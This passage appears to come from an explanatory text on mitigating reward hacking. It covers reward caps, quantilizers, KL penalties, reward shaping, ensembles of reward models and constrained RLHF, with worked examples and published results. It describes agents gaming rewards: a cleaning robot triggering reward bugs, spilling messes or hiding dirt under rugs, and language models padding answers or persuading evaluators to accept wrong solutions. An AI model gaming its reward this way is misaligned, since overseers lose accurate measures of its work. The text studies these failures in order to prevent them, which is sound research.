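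Even within the base policy's range, the size of the correlation does not determine whether maximizing Laidlaw and colleagues' bound leads to a better policy. For every correlation between 0 and 1, they construct one environment in which maximizing the bound leads to the best possible policy, and another in which a better policy exists that requires no new behaviour, but the bound never rises above zero. A designer has to compute the bound for the actual task to find out which case applies.

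A correlation of exactly 1 is sufficient if the policy does only things the base policy also does, because any gain in the proxy reward then comes with a proportional gain in the true reward. The bleach reward has that correlation on ordinary days, so the formula for λ gives a penalty of zero, which leaves the robot free to empty the cupboard. Even if the base policy empties the cupboard on one day in a thousand, a sample of a hundred days will miss it about nine times out of ten. The designer will then measure a correlation of 1 and again apply no penalty.

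Designers can partly compensate by also testing the reward on unusual behaviour. If they have the robot deliberately pour bleach down the drain for a day and include that day in the sample, the correlation drops from 1 to −0.71 and they know not to use the reward. They can only run this test if they have thought of the drain. To protect against exploits that nobody has thought of, they have to keep the policy close to the base policy, which also limits how much it can improve on the base policy.

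## Capping the reward

A cap limits the reward for any behaviour by counting every reward above a maximum as the maximum. A penalty for moving away from the base policy instead lowers the reward for unusual behaviour. Amodei and colleagues briefly suggested that capping might be an effective solution in some cases, because it removes the incentive to pursue strategies with a tiny chance of an enormous reward. They warned that choosing the right cap could be subtle, since the designer might have to limit the total reward instead of the reward at each time step.

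### Where the cap goes

Let rₜ be the reward at step t and c the maximum. A designer can apply the maximum at four points.

| Kind of cap | What training maximizes |
|---|---|
| Per step | The average of Σ min(rₜ, c) |
| Per episode | The average of min(Σ rₜ, c) |
| Per answer | The average of min(r(x, y), c) |
| On expected reward | min(the average of Σ rₜ, c) |

A per-step cap of 1 still allows 100 points in an episode of 100 steps. A language model usually gets its whole reward at the end of an answer, so a cap per answer is usually the same as a cap per episode. The order of capping and averaging matters whenever an agent can gamble. The designer applies a cap on expected reward after averaging over everything that might happen, but applies the other three caps to what actually happens, before any averaging.

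Suppose the office robot earns 10 points per episode for cleaning. It can instead spend the episode trying to trigger a bug in the reward code. With probability 0.001 the attempt works and the robot gets a million points. Otherwise it gets nothing.

| Reward | Honest cleaning | Trying the bug |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 10 | 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 |
| Cap of 10 per episode | 10 | 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 |
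| Cap of 10 on expected reward | 10 | 10 |

An episode cap of 10 reduces the bug's expected reward from a hundred times that of cleaning to a thousandth of it. At a cap of C, the bug's expected reward is 0.001 × C, so cleaning remains the better choice for any cap below 10,000. Capping the expected reward itself at 10 would only make the two options equal, giving the robot no reason to prefer cleaning.

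The episode cap works because the bug is unreliable. A bug that succeeded every time would earn 10 points under the cap, the same as cleaning, and a robot that discounts later rewards would choose whichever was quicker. The cap also has to sit outside the faulty code, because it has no effect if the agent can change its reward after the cap is applied.

### The robot that makes its own work

A cap per step and a cap per episode have different effects when a robot collects many small rewards. Suppose the office starts the day with four messes, the robot earns one point for each mess it cleans, and each cleaning or spill takes one step. A robot that cleans the four messes and stops earns 4 points, while one that repeatedly spills and then cleans for 100 steps earns 50.

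A per-step cap of 1 leaves the spilling robot with its 50 points, because it never earns more than 1 in any step. Halving the cap gives it 25 points and the robot that only cleans 2, so spilling still earns more. An episode cap of 4 gives both robots 4 points, so the robot gains nothing by spilling. If later rewards are also discounted, with γ = 0.9, cleaning without spilling returns 3.44 and alternately spilling and cleaning returns 2.70, because each spill delays the next point.

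This cap works only because it equals the number of messes at the start. With a cap of 4, the robot has a reason to spill two more messes on a day that starts with two, and no reason to clean the last three on a day that starts with seven. The designer would have to count the messes each morning, before the robot could add to them. A designer who can do that can probably also reward the robot for a clean floor, as Russell and Norvig's rule recommends, and then needs no cap to prevent spilling.

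A cap doesn't stop the robot from closing its eyes, because that earns only the ordinary maximum of 0. A cap below 0 wouldn't help either, because closing its eyes earns the robot at least as much as honest cleaning at every step, and capping both rewards at the same value can at most make them equal. Covering a stain with a rug, or giving a wrong answer that a judge accepts as right, also earns what good work would earn, so a cap can't lower the reward for either without lowering the reward for good work too.

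### A capped maximizer still maximizes

Capping a robot's reward limits how much it can earn, but the robot may still take extreme measures to make earning the maximum more certain. Suppose it earns 10 points if the office is clean at six o'clock and nothing otherwise. Ordinary cleaning achieves this on 98% of days, and on the other days somebody spills coffee just before six. If the robot locks the staff out at noon, it succeeds on 99.9% of days. Its average reward rises from 9.8 to 9.99, so a robot that maximizes average reward locks the doors. It might then also guard the sensor that checks whether the office is clean, to gain the remaining 0.01.

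The objection is correct, but a cap still limits how much such behaviour can gain. Nothing the robot does can earn more than 0.2 points above ordinary cleaning, so any penalty above 0.2 is enough to deter it. A penalty for departing from the base policy could do this even if the designer had never thought of locked doors. Without a cap, no fixed penalty is sure to be enough, because there is no limit to what an exploit might earn. The objection also assumes a perfect optimizer. A network in training may never detect a difference of 0.19 points amid the random variation between days, although this safeguard weakens as training improves.

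Another option is to stop maximizing. A satisficing agent accepts any policy that earns at least a set number of points and has no preference among those that do. If the threshold is 9.5 points, the robot no longer prefers locking the doors, but it may still lock them, depending on how it chooses among acceptable policies.

A quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2015, makes that choice at random from behaviour the designer already trusts. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an exact definition. The agent ranks everything the base policy might do by proxy reward and keeps the top fraction q. Apart from ties at the cutoff, the probability of doing x is then

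P(x)/q if x is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise

where P(x) is its probability under the base policy. No behaviour can become more than 1/q times as likely as before, and so the average harm, if harm is never negative, cannot exceed 1/q times the base policy's. Consider the robot that normally empties the bleach cupboard into the drain on one day in a thousand. If its reward is litres of bleach, a maximizer empties the cupboard every day. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so on one day in a hundred.

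*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The apple is probably safe even if nobody has inspected it. The main difficulty, which the paper also raises, is where a trusted distribution would come from. The designer has to choose q too. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) defines a quantilizing agent with a threshold that the designer supplies, and leaves open when an agent could adjust its own threshold. The guarantee weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each step separately. With q = 0.5, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as under the trusted distribution.

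*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not expect limits on the amount of optimization to improve safety enough to justify the lost performance, because they restrict all of an agent's planning and execution. This criticism applies to a quantilizer, which can only choose among things the base policy might already do. It applies less to a cap, which lets the agent find a new and better way of cleaning as long as the result earns no more than the maximum.

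### Rare jackpots and the KL penalty

The million-point bug is an extreme case of a more general problem. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty can fail completely when a proxy reward has rare and very large errors. They write the proxy reward U as the sum of true utility V and an error X:

U = V + X

Whether the penalty can work depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

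e^(sx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every s > 0

Extreme values become rare much faster in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, than in a heavy-tailed one. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous, not because both are fairly large.

The proof changes the base policy so that episodes with a reward above some high level t become more common, occurring with probability c/t. Because each of these episodes has a reward above t, together they add about c points or more to the average reward. The resulting KL divergence from the base policy depends on how rare these episodes were before. The following figures use c = 10 and assume that the base policy exceeds t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in the light-tailed case.

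| Level t | Share of episodes above t after the change | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail | Largest gain if a cap limits reward to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 0.001 |

Without a cap, the policy gains about 10 points or more in every row. Under a light tail the divergence stays near 10, so a strong enough penalty makes the change unprofitable. Under a heavy tail the divergence shrinks towards zero, and the policy comes out ahead against a penalty of any strength if t is high enough. Meanwhile the true utility hardly changes. In the last row the policy behaves like the base policy in all but one episode in 100,000, so its average utility is about the same unless utility itself has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues name this outcome, a very high proxy reward with no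 more utility than the base policy, catastrophic Goodhart. (A chi-squared penalty would catch the change in this example, because that divergence is already about 100,000 in the first row.)

A bounded reward prevents this failure, as the last column shows. If an episode occurs once in 100,000 and earns at most 100 points, it adds at most 0.001 to the average. The policy can no longer make a large gain with negligible divergence, so a KL penalty can again outweigh the gain from rare, high-reward episodes.

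Capping only the expected reward does not help, and Kwa and colleagues argue that it leads directly to the failure. If the designer caps the average reward at 10 and penalizes KL divergence, the policy can reach that average by giving better answers, which requires changing many of them, or by getting one huge reward in 100,000 episodes, at a divergence of 0.0003. Both methods earn the same capped reward, but the second incurs a smaller penalty. All nearly optimal policies therefore have about the same true utility as the base policy. The same problem arose in the office example, where a cap on expected reward made exploiting the bug score the same as honest cleaning.

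Heavy tails also affect satisficing. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that picks at random among behaviours whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the proxy's error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually returns average utility to the base policy's level, because almost every behaviour that passes a very high threshold does so through error. A satisficer or a quantilizer is therefore safe only if the proxy reward it requires is modest.

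To test whether real reward models have heavy tails, they examined two, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Each scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts from a chat model. The rewards looked light-tailed, except that the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for unusually high-scoring inputs found nothing worth exploiting. A policy that used the best of these inputs 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of about 13 and an average reward less than 0.03 higher. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and the models are small and old, so the results offer limited reassurance about current ones.

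Light tails do not make a reward safe either. Kwa and colleagues prove that true utility rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens, but only if the errors are independent of utility as well as light-tailed. With real reward models, true scores can fall under strong optimization, and they favour the explanation that the errors are not independent of utility. In one of their examples, the reward model makes errors only on answers of middling quality, and those answers get all the highest scores. A cap removes extreme rewards, but it does not correct a reward model that consistently scores the wrong answers higher.

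### Ceilings, windows and curves

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of limiting a language model's reward. They first trained Gemma2-2B, a model with two billion parameters, to imitate good answers. They then trained a reward model, which picked the better of two answers about 70% of the time, and optimized the language model against it with PPO. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that also trains a critic, a second network that predicts how much reward an answer will receive. The language model learns from the difference between the reward and the prediction.

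When Fu and colleagues capped the reward at a fixed maximum, such as 5 points, lowering the cap reduced the proxy reward but raised the share of answers that a judge preferred to the starting model's. A KL penalty ten times as strong had a similar effect.

They then compared ways of transforming the reward. Clipping replaced any reward outside a window with the nearest edge of the window, which ran from one standard deviation below the running mean to one above it. Standardizing subtracted the running mean and divided by the running standard deviation. Min-max scaling placed each reward between the lowest and highest seen so far, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method they propose is a saturating reward:

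r′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

Here r is the reward model's score for the answer, and r_ref is its score for an answer that the starting model gives to the same prompt. They average the result over ten such reference answers, although a single one worked about as well. The curve is a sigmoid, which is S-shaped, and subtracting r_ref centres it so that an answer that scores the same as the reference earns 0.5. Scoring 2 points above the reference raises the reward to 0.88, but another 2 points raise it only to 0.98. Under the usual statistical model of preferences, r′ is also the probability the reward model assigns to the new answer being preferred to the reference.

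Training lasted one pass through the data. DeepSeek-V3, a larger model, then compared the resulting answers with the starting model's on a public benchmark. The win rates in the table correct for length, because judges tend to favour long answers. DeepSeek-V3 also graded answers on MT-Bench, a test with scores from 0 to 10.

| Treatment of the reward | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench score |
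|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Unshaped reward | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipping to a moving window | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Standardizing | 0.0% | 1.51 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Centred sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The unshaped reward ruined the model. When asked for presentation slides about chip design, it once replied with a meaningless string of technical and aerospace terms. The judge's exact standards hardly matter for detecting failures like this, but they matter more for the difference of about four points between the two best methods. The comparison gives no margin of error for that difference, and it is weak evidence that the sigmoid is better.

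### Why clipping failed

Clipping the reward did no better than leaving it alone, probably because the ceiling moved. If the mean reward is 0 and the standard deviation is 1 early in training, the ceiling is 1. Once typical answers score 1, the running mean moves towards 1 and the ceiling towards 2. The policy can therefore keep increasing its reward by raising its scores. Consistent with this, the answers of the model trained with clipping grew to more than three times the length of the starting model's.

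The limits of min-max scaling move too, but the result always lies between 0 and 1. As the range of scores widens, each extra point from the reward model adds less to the scaled reward. The KL penalty does not shrink, so it counts for relatively more. This would explain why min-max scaling worked and clipping did not, but nobody has isolated the cause. Training with the same window frozen at its initial position would test this directly.

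Results from longer training fit this explanation. When Fu and colleagues trained for twice as long, the win rate under min-max scaling fell, while the win rate under the centred sigmoid, which has fixed limits and a fixed reference point, stayed high and stable.

A capped reward can still be gamed. Fu and colleagues also tried a steeper sigmoid, shifted so that the reward rose fastest for answers 3 points above the reference. The reward never exceeded 1, but the model learned slowly at first and later gamed it. They found that the reward model's preferences matched the judge's only up to a preference of about 0.8, or roughly 1.4 points above the reference. The shifted curve gave most of its reward beyond that point, where a higher score no longer reliably meant a better answer.

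Some of the benefit may have little to do with gaming. Very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable, which can ruin training even when the model isn't gaming the reward. Fu and colleagues prove that the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)² if each reward stays between −1 and 1. With their discount factor of 0.999 this limit is a million, so the theorem explains little. A simpler and better explanation is that each answer receives only one shaped reward between 0 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed a quarter.

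If stability is the main benefit, the sigmoid should matter less for algorithms without a critic. Fu and colleagues tested this on a second dataset with GRPO, which needs no critic because it compares several answers to the same prompt, and found a smaller effect. With Llama 3.1, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% under an unshaped reward and to about 62% with the sigmoid. With Qwen3, the unshaped reward finished slightly ahead, at 84% against 81%. Under PPO, by contrast, the win rate of a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model fell to zero without the sigmoid and stayed stable with it.

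A model judged the answers in all these comparisons. As a check, two of the researchers rated 200 pairs from the second dataset. They agreed with the model judge on about 75% of pairs, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (78%). The check covered only one model trained with the sigmoid, and it used GPT-5-nano as the judge instead of the DeepSeek model that judged the answers for the table.

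Fu and colleagues also concede that the sigmoid does little to improve the best result reached during training. It mainly helps by keeping the model good for longer, so the designer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. A designer who could measure true quality throughout training might do almost as well by stopping early with the unshaped reward.

### Steering a finished model

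Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, study caps without any further training of the language model. A reward model steers the model's choice of words as it writes. They derive how far a bounded reward can move the model from its base policy. For a given prompt, the policy that best balances reward r against a KL penalty of strength β is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

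where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If every reward lies between 0 and B, the exponential lies between 1 and e^(B/β), and Z(x) is at least 1. No answer can then become more than e^(B/β) times as likely as before, and the KL divergence cannot exceed B/β. With B = 2 and β = 1, the factor is at most 7.4. A quantilizer with q = 0.135 gives the same guarantee.

This result implies that halving the range of rewards lowers the limit on divergence as much as doubling the KL penalty does. The guarantee requires a floor on rewards as well as a ceiling, because without a floor, an answer at the ceiling could still score far above the lowest-scoring answers.

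Wang and colleagues prove that, if the reward model expresses the user's preferences correctly, the best reward within these limits is B for every answer above some threshold and 0 for every answer below it, rather than the original score with its top cut off. The threshold is the average utility of the steered model's answers. In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and β is 1. The second row below adds a plain cap of 1.5 for comparison.

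| Reward for slanted and neutral answers | Share of neutral answers | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own values, 1 and 2 | 23% | 1.23 |
| The same with a cap of 1.5, so 1 and 1.5 | 15% | 1.15 |
| Threshold reward, 0 and 3 | 69% | 1.69 |

The threshold reward exaggerates the user's preference enough to overcome the model's habit, whereas a plain cap weakens a preference that was already too weak. But the proof assumes that the reward model is accurate. An answer that passes the threshold because of an error still receives the full reward B. A hard threshold also makes tiny differences in score decisive, so in practice Wang and colleagues use a sigmoid centred on the threshold.

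They compared the alternatives with Qwen3-8B and two decoders, which are procedures for choosing the next token. One, controlled decoding, trains a small network to predict the final reward from a partial answer. The other, ARGS, applies the reward model directly to each candidate continuation. The table shows the average score from the reward model.

| Decoder | No steering | Uncapped reward | Plain cap | Softened threshold |
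|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled decoding | 2.95 | 3.10 | 2.96 | 3.37 |
| ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.29 | 3.40 |

With controlled decoding, the plain cap lost almost all of the gain from steering, but with ARGS it did slightly better than the uncapped reward. Wang and colleagues say the plain cap is weak because it treats excellent answers the same as merely acceptable ones.

But the reward model that guided the answers also scored them. A cap stops the policy from seeking that model's highest scores, so a lower score may mean worse answers or only less gaming. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare steered answers with unsteered ones. As they strengthened the steering with the uncapped reward model, its scores rose, but GPT-4 rated the steered answers at least as good as the unsteered ones in fewer than 40% of comparisons. Capping the reward for each token at 2 or 5 raised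 that share. Both caps also lowered the reward model's scores, so a designer who looked only at those scores would have rejected them. With the cap of 2, gaming did not appear even under strong steering.

The softened threshold has better support than the plain cap. GPT-4 rated its answers at least as good as those from uncapped steering in about 67% of comparisons on average. The softened threshold also scored higher than uncapped steering under a different reward model, but Wang and colleagues did not test the plain cap with that reward model.

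### Choosing the maximum

For tasks with a natural end, the obvious maximum is what complete and honest work earns. Suppose honest work reliably earns h, and an exploit succeeds with probability p and otherwise earns nothing. Under an episode cap of C that is no lower than h, the exploit is worth at most pC, so honest work is better when

C < h/p

A cap at exactly h protects against every exploit of this kind that sometimes fails, while a cap at twice h protects only against those that succeed less than half the time. Setting the cap above h therefore gives up some protection, but the designer may need to do so if nobody knows exactly how much honest work can earn.

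A reward model's scores have no natural maximum, so the designer has to find where they stop being informative. One way is to have people judge answers with a wide range of scores, then set the limit near the point where higher scores no longer correspond to better answers. In Fu and colleagues' first experiment, that point was about 1.4 above the reference. The sample has to include answers from models that have already been partly optimized, because the base policy rarely produces answers with very high scores. The limit should then stay fixed while the policy trains, since a limit that rises with the policy's scores may not constrain them.

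Every cap makes some good results count the same as excellent ones. Under a cap of 10, a robot that could do work worth 10 or work worth 15 has no reason to choose the better job. A saturating reward, which levels off gradually, keeps a small incentive to improve, but it also keeps the same small incentive to exploit high scores. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that how quickly the reward should level off is still an open question.

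A cap also changes an agent's attitude to risk. Without one, an agent that maximizes its average reward prefers a one-in-five chance of 100 points, worth 20 on average, to a certain 10. A cap of 10 reduces the gamble's average to 2, so the agent takes the certain 10 instead. This is desirable if the 100 points come from a bug and harmful if they come from a real achievement, but the cap treats both the same way. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, whose true reward is profit, which has a heavy tail. With clipped rewards, it would have no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account. Researchers routinely clip changes in the score of Atari games to between −1 and 1 without such trouble, though. Capping suits work like cleaning, which is finished once the floor is clean, much better than work whose value lies in rare, exceptional results.

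## Combining several measures

Designers can score the same work with several measures, so that an agent that fools one still has to satisfy the rest. Amodei and colleagues suggest combining the measures by taking their average, minimum or a quantile. This approach assumes that the measures have different flaws, since adding more does not help if the same trick fools all of them.

### Three instruments and four strategies

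Suppose a camera, a dust sensor and a user each score the office robot's work from 0 to 10. The designer can combine the scores in several ways. In the table, the quantile is the median, the middle of the three scores. The weighted sum gives the camera's score a weight of 10%, the dust sensor's 30% and the user's 60%.

| Strategy | Camera | Dust sensor | User | Average | Minimum | Median | Weighted sum |
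|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum the floor | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Vacuum and mop | 2 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 8.6 |
| Trigger a bug in the camera's software | 40 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 1 | 1 | 4.9 |
| Lay rugs over the dirt | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Mopping gives the cleanest floor, but the camera counts reflections on the wet surface as stains. The bug makes the camera report a score of 40, far outside its scale.

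A robot that maximizes the average triggers the bug, because one absurd score outweighs two bad ones. Capping the camera's score at 10 would reduce the bug's average to 4. The minimum and the median rule out the bug without a cap. The minimum also rules out mopping, since a single mistaken low score is enough to disqualify good work. The median can handle one wrong score, whether too high or too low, but a trick that inflates two of the three scores would get past it. The weighted sum ranks the first three strategies correctly only because the designer guessed that the camera was the least reliable instrument.

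The rugs win under every rule except the average, and they would win there too if the camera had no bug. Perfect cleaning would also score 10 on all three instruments, so no formula that uses only these scores can distinguish it from the rugs.

The minimum and the median also require all the measures to use the same scale, and reward models do not automatically share one. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only how much better one answer is than another to the same prompt. It could score every answer to a prompt five points lower and fit the comparisons equally well, and the minimum would then depend on that model alone. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

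### The error that averaging leaves behind

The benefit of averaging depends on how strongly the measures' errors correlate. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula. If each of J measures has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then the variance of the average's error is

σ² × [1/J + (1 − 1/J) ρ]

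The table gives this variance as a multiple of σ².

| Correlation between errors | 1 measure | 4 measures | 100 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

A hundred measures almost eliminate the problem if their errors are independent, but do little better than four if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. In an experiment with language-model judges, Afrin and Shihab found that four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. By the formula, this implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8 independent ones. The judges may be worth more than these figures suggest, because the experiment measured errors against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like an error shared by all the others.

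Comparing measures can reveal gaming only when their errors differ. The three instruments all make the same error about the rugs, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can never reveal a shared error. If every judge overrates an answer by two points, the scores are the same as if the answer really were two points better. Only evidence from outside the group of measures, such as what somebody finds by lifting a rug, can reveal a shared error.

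### Ensembles of reward models

For language models, the usual way to get several measures is to train an ensemble of reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using Gao, Schulman and Hilton's setup. A gold-standard reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers, and the team trained five much smaller reward models on those labels. The five differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

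They compared the average of the five scores with two more cautious rules. One took the lowest score. The other subtracted a multiple of the variance between the scores from the average, which penalizes answers that the reward models disagree about.

The simplest way to optimize against a reward is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. With n as high as 12,500 and accurate labels, all three rules raised the final gold score about 30% above the mean for single reward models. With noisy labels, the improvement reached 70 to 75%. As n grew, the gold score never fell under the two cautious rules, but averaging let it fall when the labels were noisy, which is the weakness the camera bug illustrates.

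Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced the decline in gold score but eliminated it only after the team added a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as strong, which substantially reduced performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues used preferences from people and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained language model would share too many errors, so they pretrained five models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. They trained each into a reward model five times, with different seeds. All 25 reward models for a given task and size were about equally accurate on familiar data. But their scores diverged on answers selected for high reward, especially between reward models from different pretraining runs.

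The table shows how often best-of-n selection beat the starting model at summarizing posts from Reddit, according to a larger reward model.

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Average of five from the same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Average of five from different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

Combining models with different pretraining helped more than combining models that differed only in their seeds, but pretraining a language model five times takes a lot of compute. The formula for combining the scores mattered less. The plain average was usually the best or close to it, while the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

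Even the more diverse ensembles did not prevent gaming. After reinforcement learning, about half of the answers in a dialogue task were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. Those from models trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims contains fewer errors. Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these changes. For example, people had slightly preferred longer summaries, and training amplified that preference far beyond anything in the data.

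The evaluator can share the errors too. Eisenstein and colleagues found more gaming when they used a different language model that had never seen the preference data as the judge than when they used the large reward model trained on that data.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later studies support the view that shared errors matter more than the formula for combining measures. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) repeated the cycle of collecting preferences and training several times. The methods it tested for combining reward models performed similarly, so it recommends choosing among them by how much computation they need. Using an ensemble helped more with reward models of 160 million parameters than with ones of 70 million.

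*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy reward is close to the true reward on the base model's answers, a model trained on the proxy also does well by the true reward. This helps explain why ensembles work. Averaging reward models from different training runs can bring the proxy closer to the true reward by cancelling their random differences, though it cannot cancel a mistake that every run makes.

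Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, give an example of such a mistake. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems without giving it the answers. An evaluator model read each solution and was asked whether the answer was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to repeat its final answer and assert that no other conclusion was logical.

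They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators from different model families. This is a fairly cautious method because the rewards are logarithms, so one evaluator that is almost certain an answer is wrong pulls the average down sharply. Accuracy still collapsed, because the model found forms of argument that most of the evaluators accepted. Showing the evaluator the correct answer for just 1% of problems worked better than adding three evaluators, and largely prevented the collapse. Showing the correct answer for 10% of problems kept accuracy stable.

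Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of choosing among 32 answers to each mathematics problem. Each method used up to five judges.

| Method | Share of problems where the chosen answer was correct |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 7.5% |
| Average | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Average minus a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |
| A perfect judge | 36.7% |

Two more elaborate methods scored 9.2% and 10.8%. With only 120 test problems, no method's difference from simple averaging was statistically reliable. Averaging all five judges did beat using one at random, by 2.8 percentage points. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so the exact figures are a poor guide to how stronger systems would perform. Every method fell far short of a perfect judge, which suggests that better evidence would have helped more than a better formula.

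### Penalties and limits

Several measures can also describe different goals, such as a clean floor and unbroken plants. Averaging makes less sense here, because an extra clean room doesn't compensate for a broken plant unless the designer decides it does.

A soft penalty subtracts points for each breakage, and the agent will break things whenever that pays. The penalty in CleaningGridWorld worked because it exceeded what the agent gained by covering dirt. A hard constraint instead sets a limit and rules out every policy that exceeds it, whatever the policy earns:

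maximize J(π, R) subject to J(π, C) ≤ d

J(π, R) is again the policy's average reward, J(π, C) is its average cost, such as the number of broken plants, and d is the limit.

Learning algorithms usually enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty per unit of cost that changes during training. The penalty rises while the cost is above the limit and falls, though never below zero, while the cost is under it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare this to a thermostat. The designer sets the limit, as someone sets a temperature, and the algorithm looks for the penalty that achieves it.

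Suppose the robot cleans ten rooms per shift. Hurrying through a room earns it 3 extra points but breaks a plant half the time. The designer will accept an average of one broken plant per shift, so the robot can hurry through two rooms.

| Rule | Extra points per shift | Broken plants per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 4 per plant | 30 before the penalty | 5 |
| Penalty of 8 per plant | 0 | 0 |
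| Lagrange multiplier | 6 on average, before the charge | 1 on average |
| Penalty of 8, only on the average number of plants above 1 | 6 | 1 |

At a penalty of 4, hurrying earns 3 points per room and loses 2 on average, so the robot hurries everywhere. At a penalty of 8, it never hurries, even in the two rooms where the designer would allow it. The multiplier should settle at 6, where hurrying breaks even, but the robot then has no reason to prefer hurrying in two rooms to hurrying in none or ten. If it responds fully to every change in the penalty, it alternates between hurrying everywhere and hurrying nowhere. It stays within the limit on average, but breaks about five plants on one shift in five. If training stops at the wrong moment, the robot will always hurry.

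*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) raises this objection to Lagrange multipliers, because the policies from different stages of training satisfy the limit only on average and nobody can average the parameters of a large model. It proposes a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit, as in the last row. The robot can then hurry through two rooms without a penalty, but it would lose 4 points and gain 3 by hurrying through a third. The penalty still has to be large enough, because at 4 per plant above the limit the robot would again hurry everywhere.

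All these limits apply to averages, so even a robot that hurries through exactly two rooms will break two plants on a quarter of its shifts. This matters more when the harm is serious. Safe RLHF trains one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is, then maximizes helpfulness while limiting average harm. A language model can meet this limit and still occasionally give a very harmful answer if its other answers are harmless. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes stricter limits, including one that requires high confidence that the model is safe and another that constrains the whole distribution of harm scores.

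### Stopping each reward at its threshold

Designers can also limit the rewards themselves. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers used an average of other text-quality metrics to stand in for the true reward.

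They first trained the model on each reward separately. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell, and they call the value of that reward at the peak its proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two separate proxy points. They estimated this pair by fitting a surface to the results of several training runs.

They then used the proxy points as thresholds. In the most successful version, the model had to reach both thresholds exactly while staying as close as possible to the base policy. Each reward had its own Lagrange multiplier, which could be negative, so training pushed a reward back down if it overshot. A cap would only have removed the incentive to raise a reward further, and one reward could still have passed its proxy point as a side effect of raising the other.

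This version scored better in evaluation than ordinary training with fixed weights, even though both methods had ten preliminary runs to choose settings. It also stayed more stable when training lasted three times as long. A version that only required the rewards to reach their thresholds did nearly as well. Another, which maximized the rewards without letting them exceed the thresholds, did worse, probably because its training was less stable.

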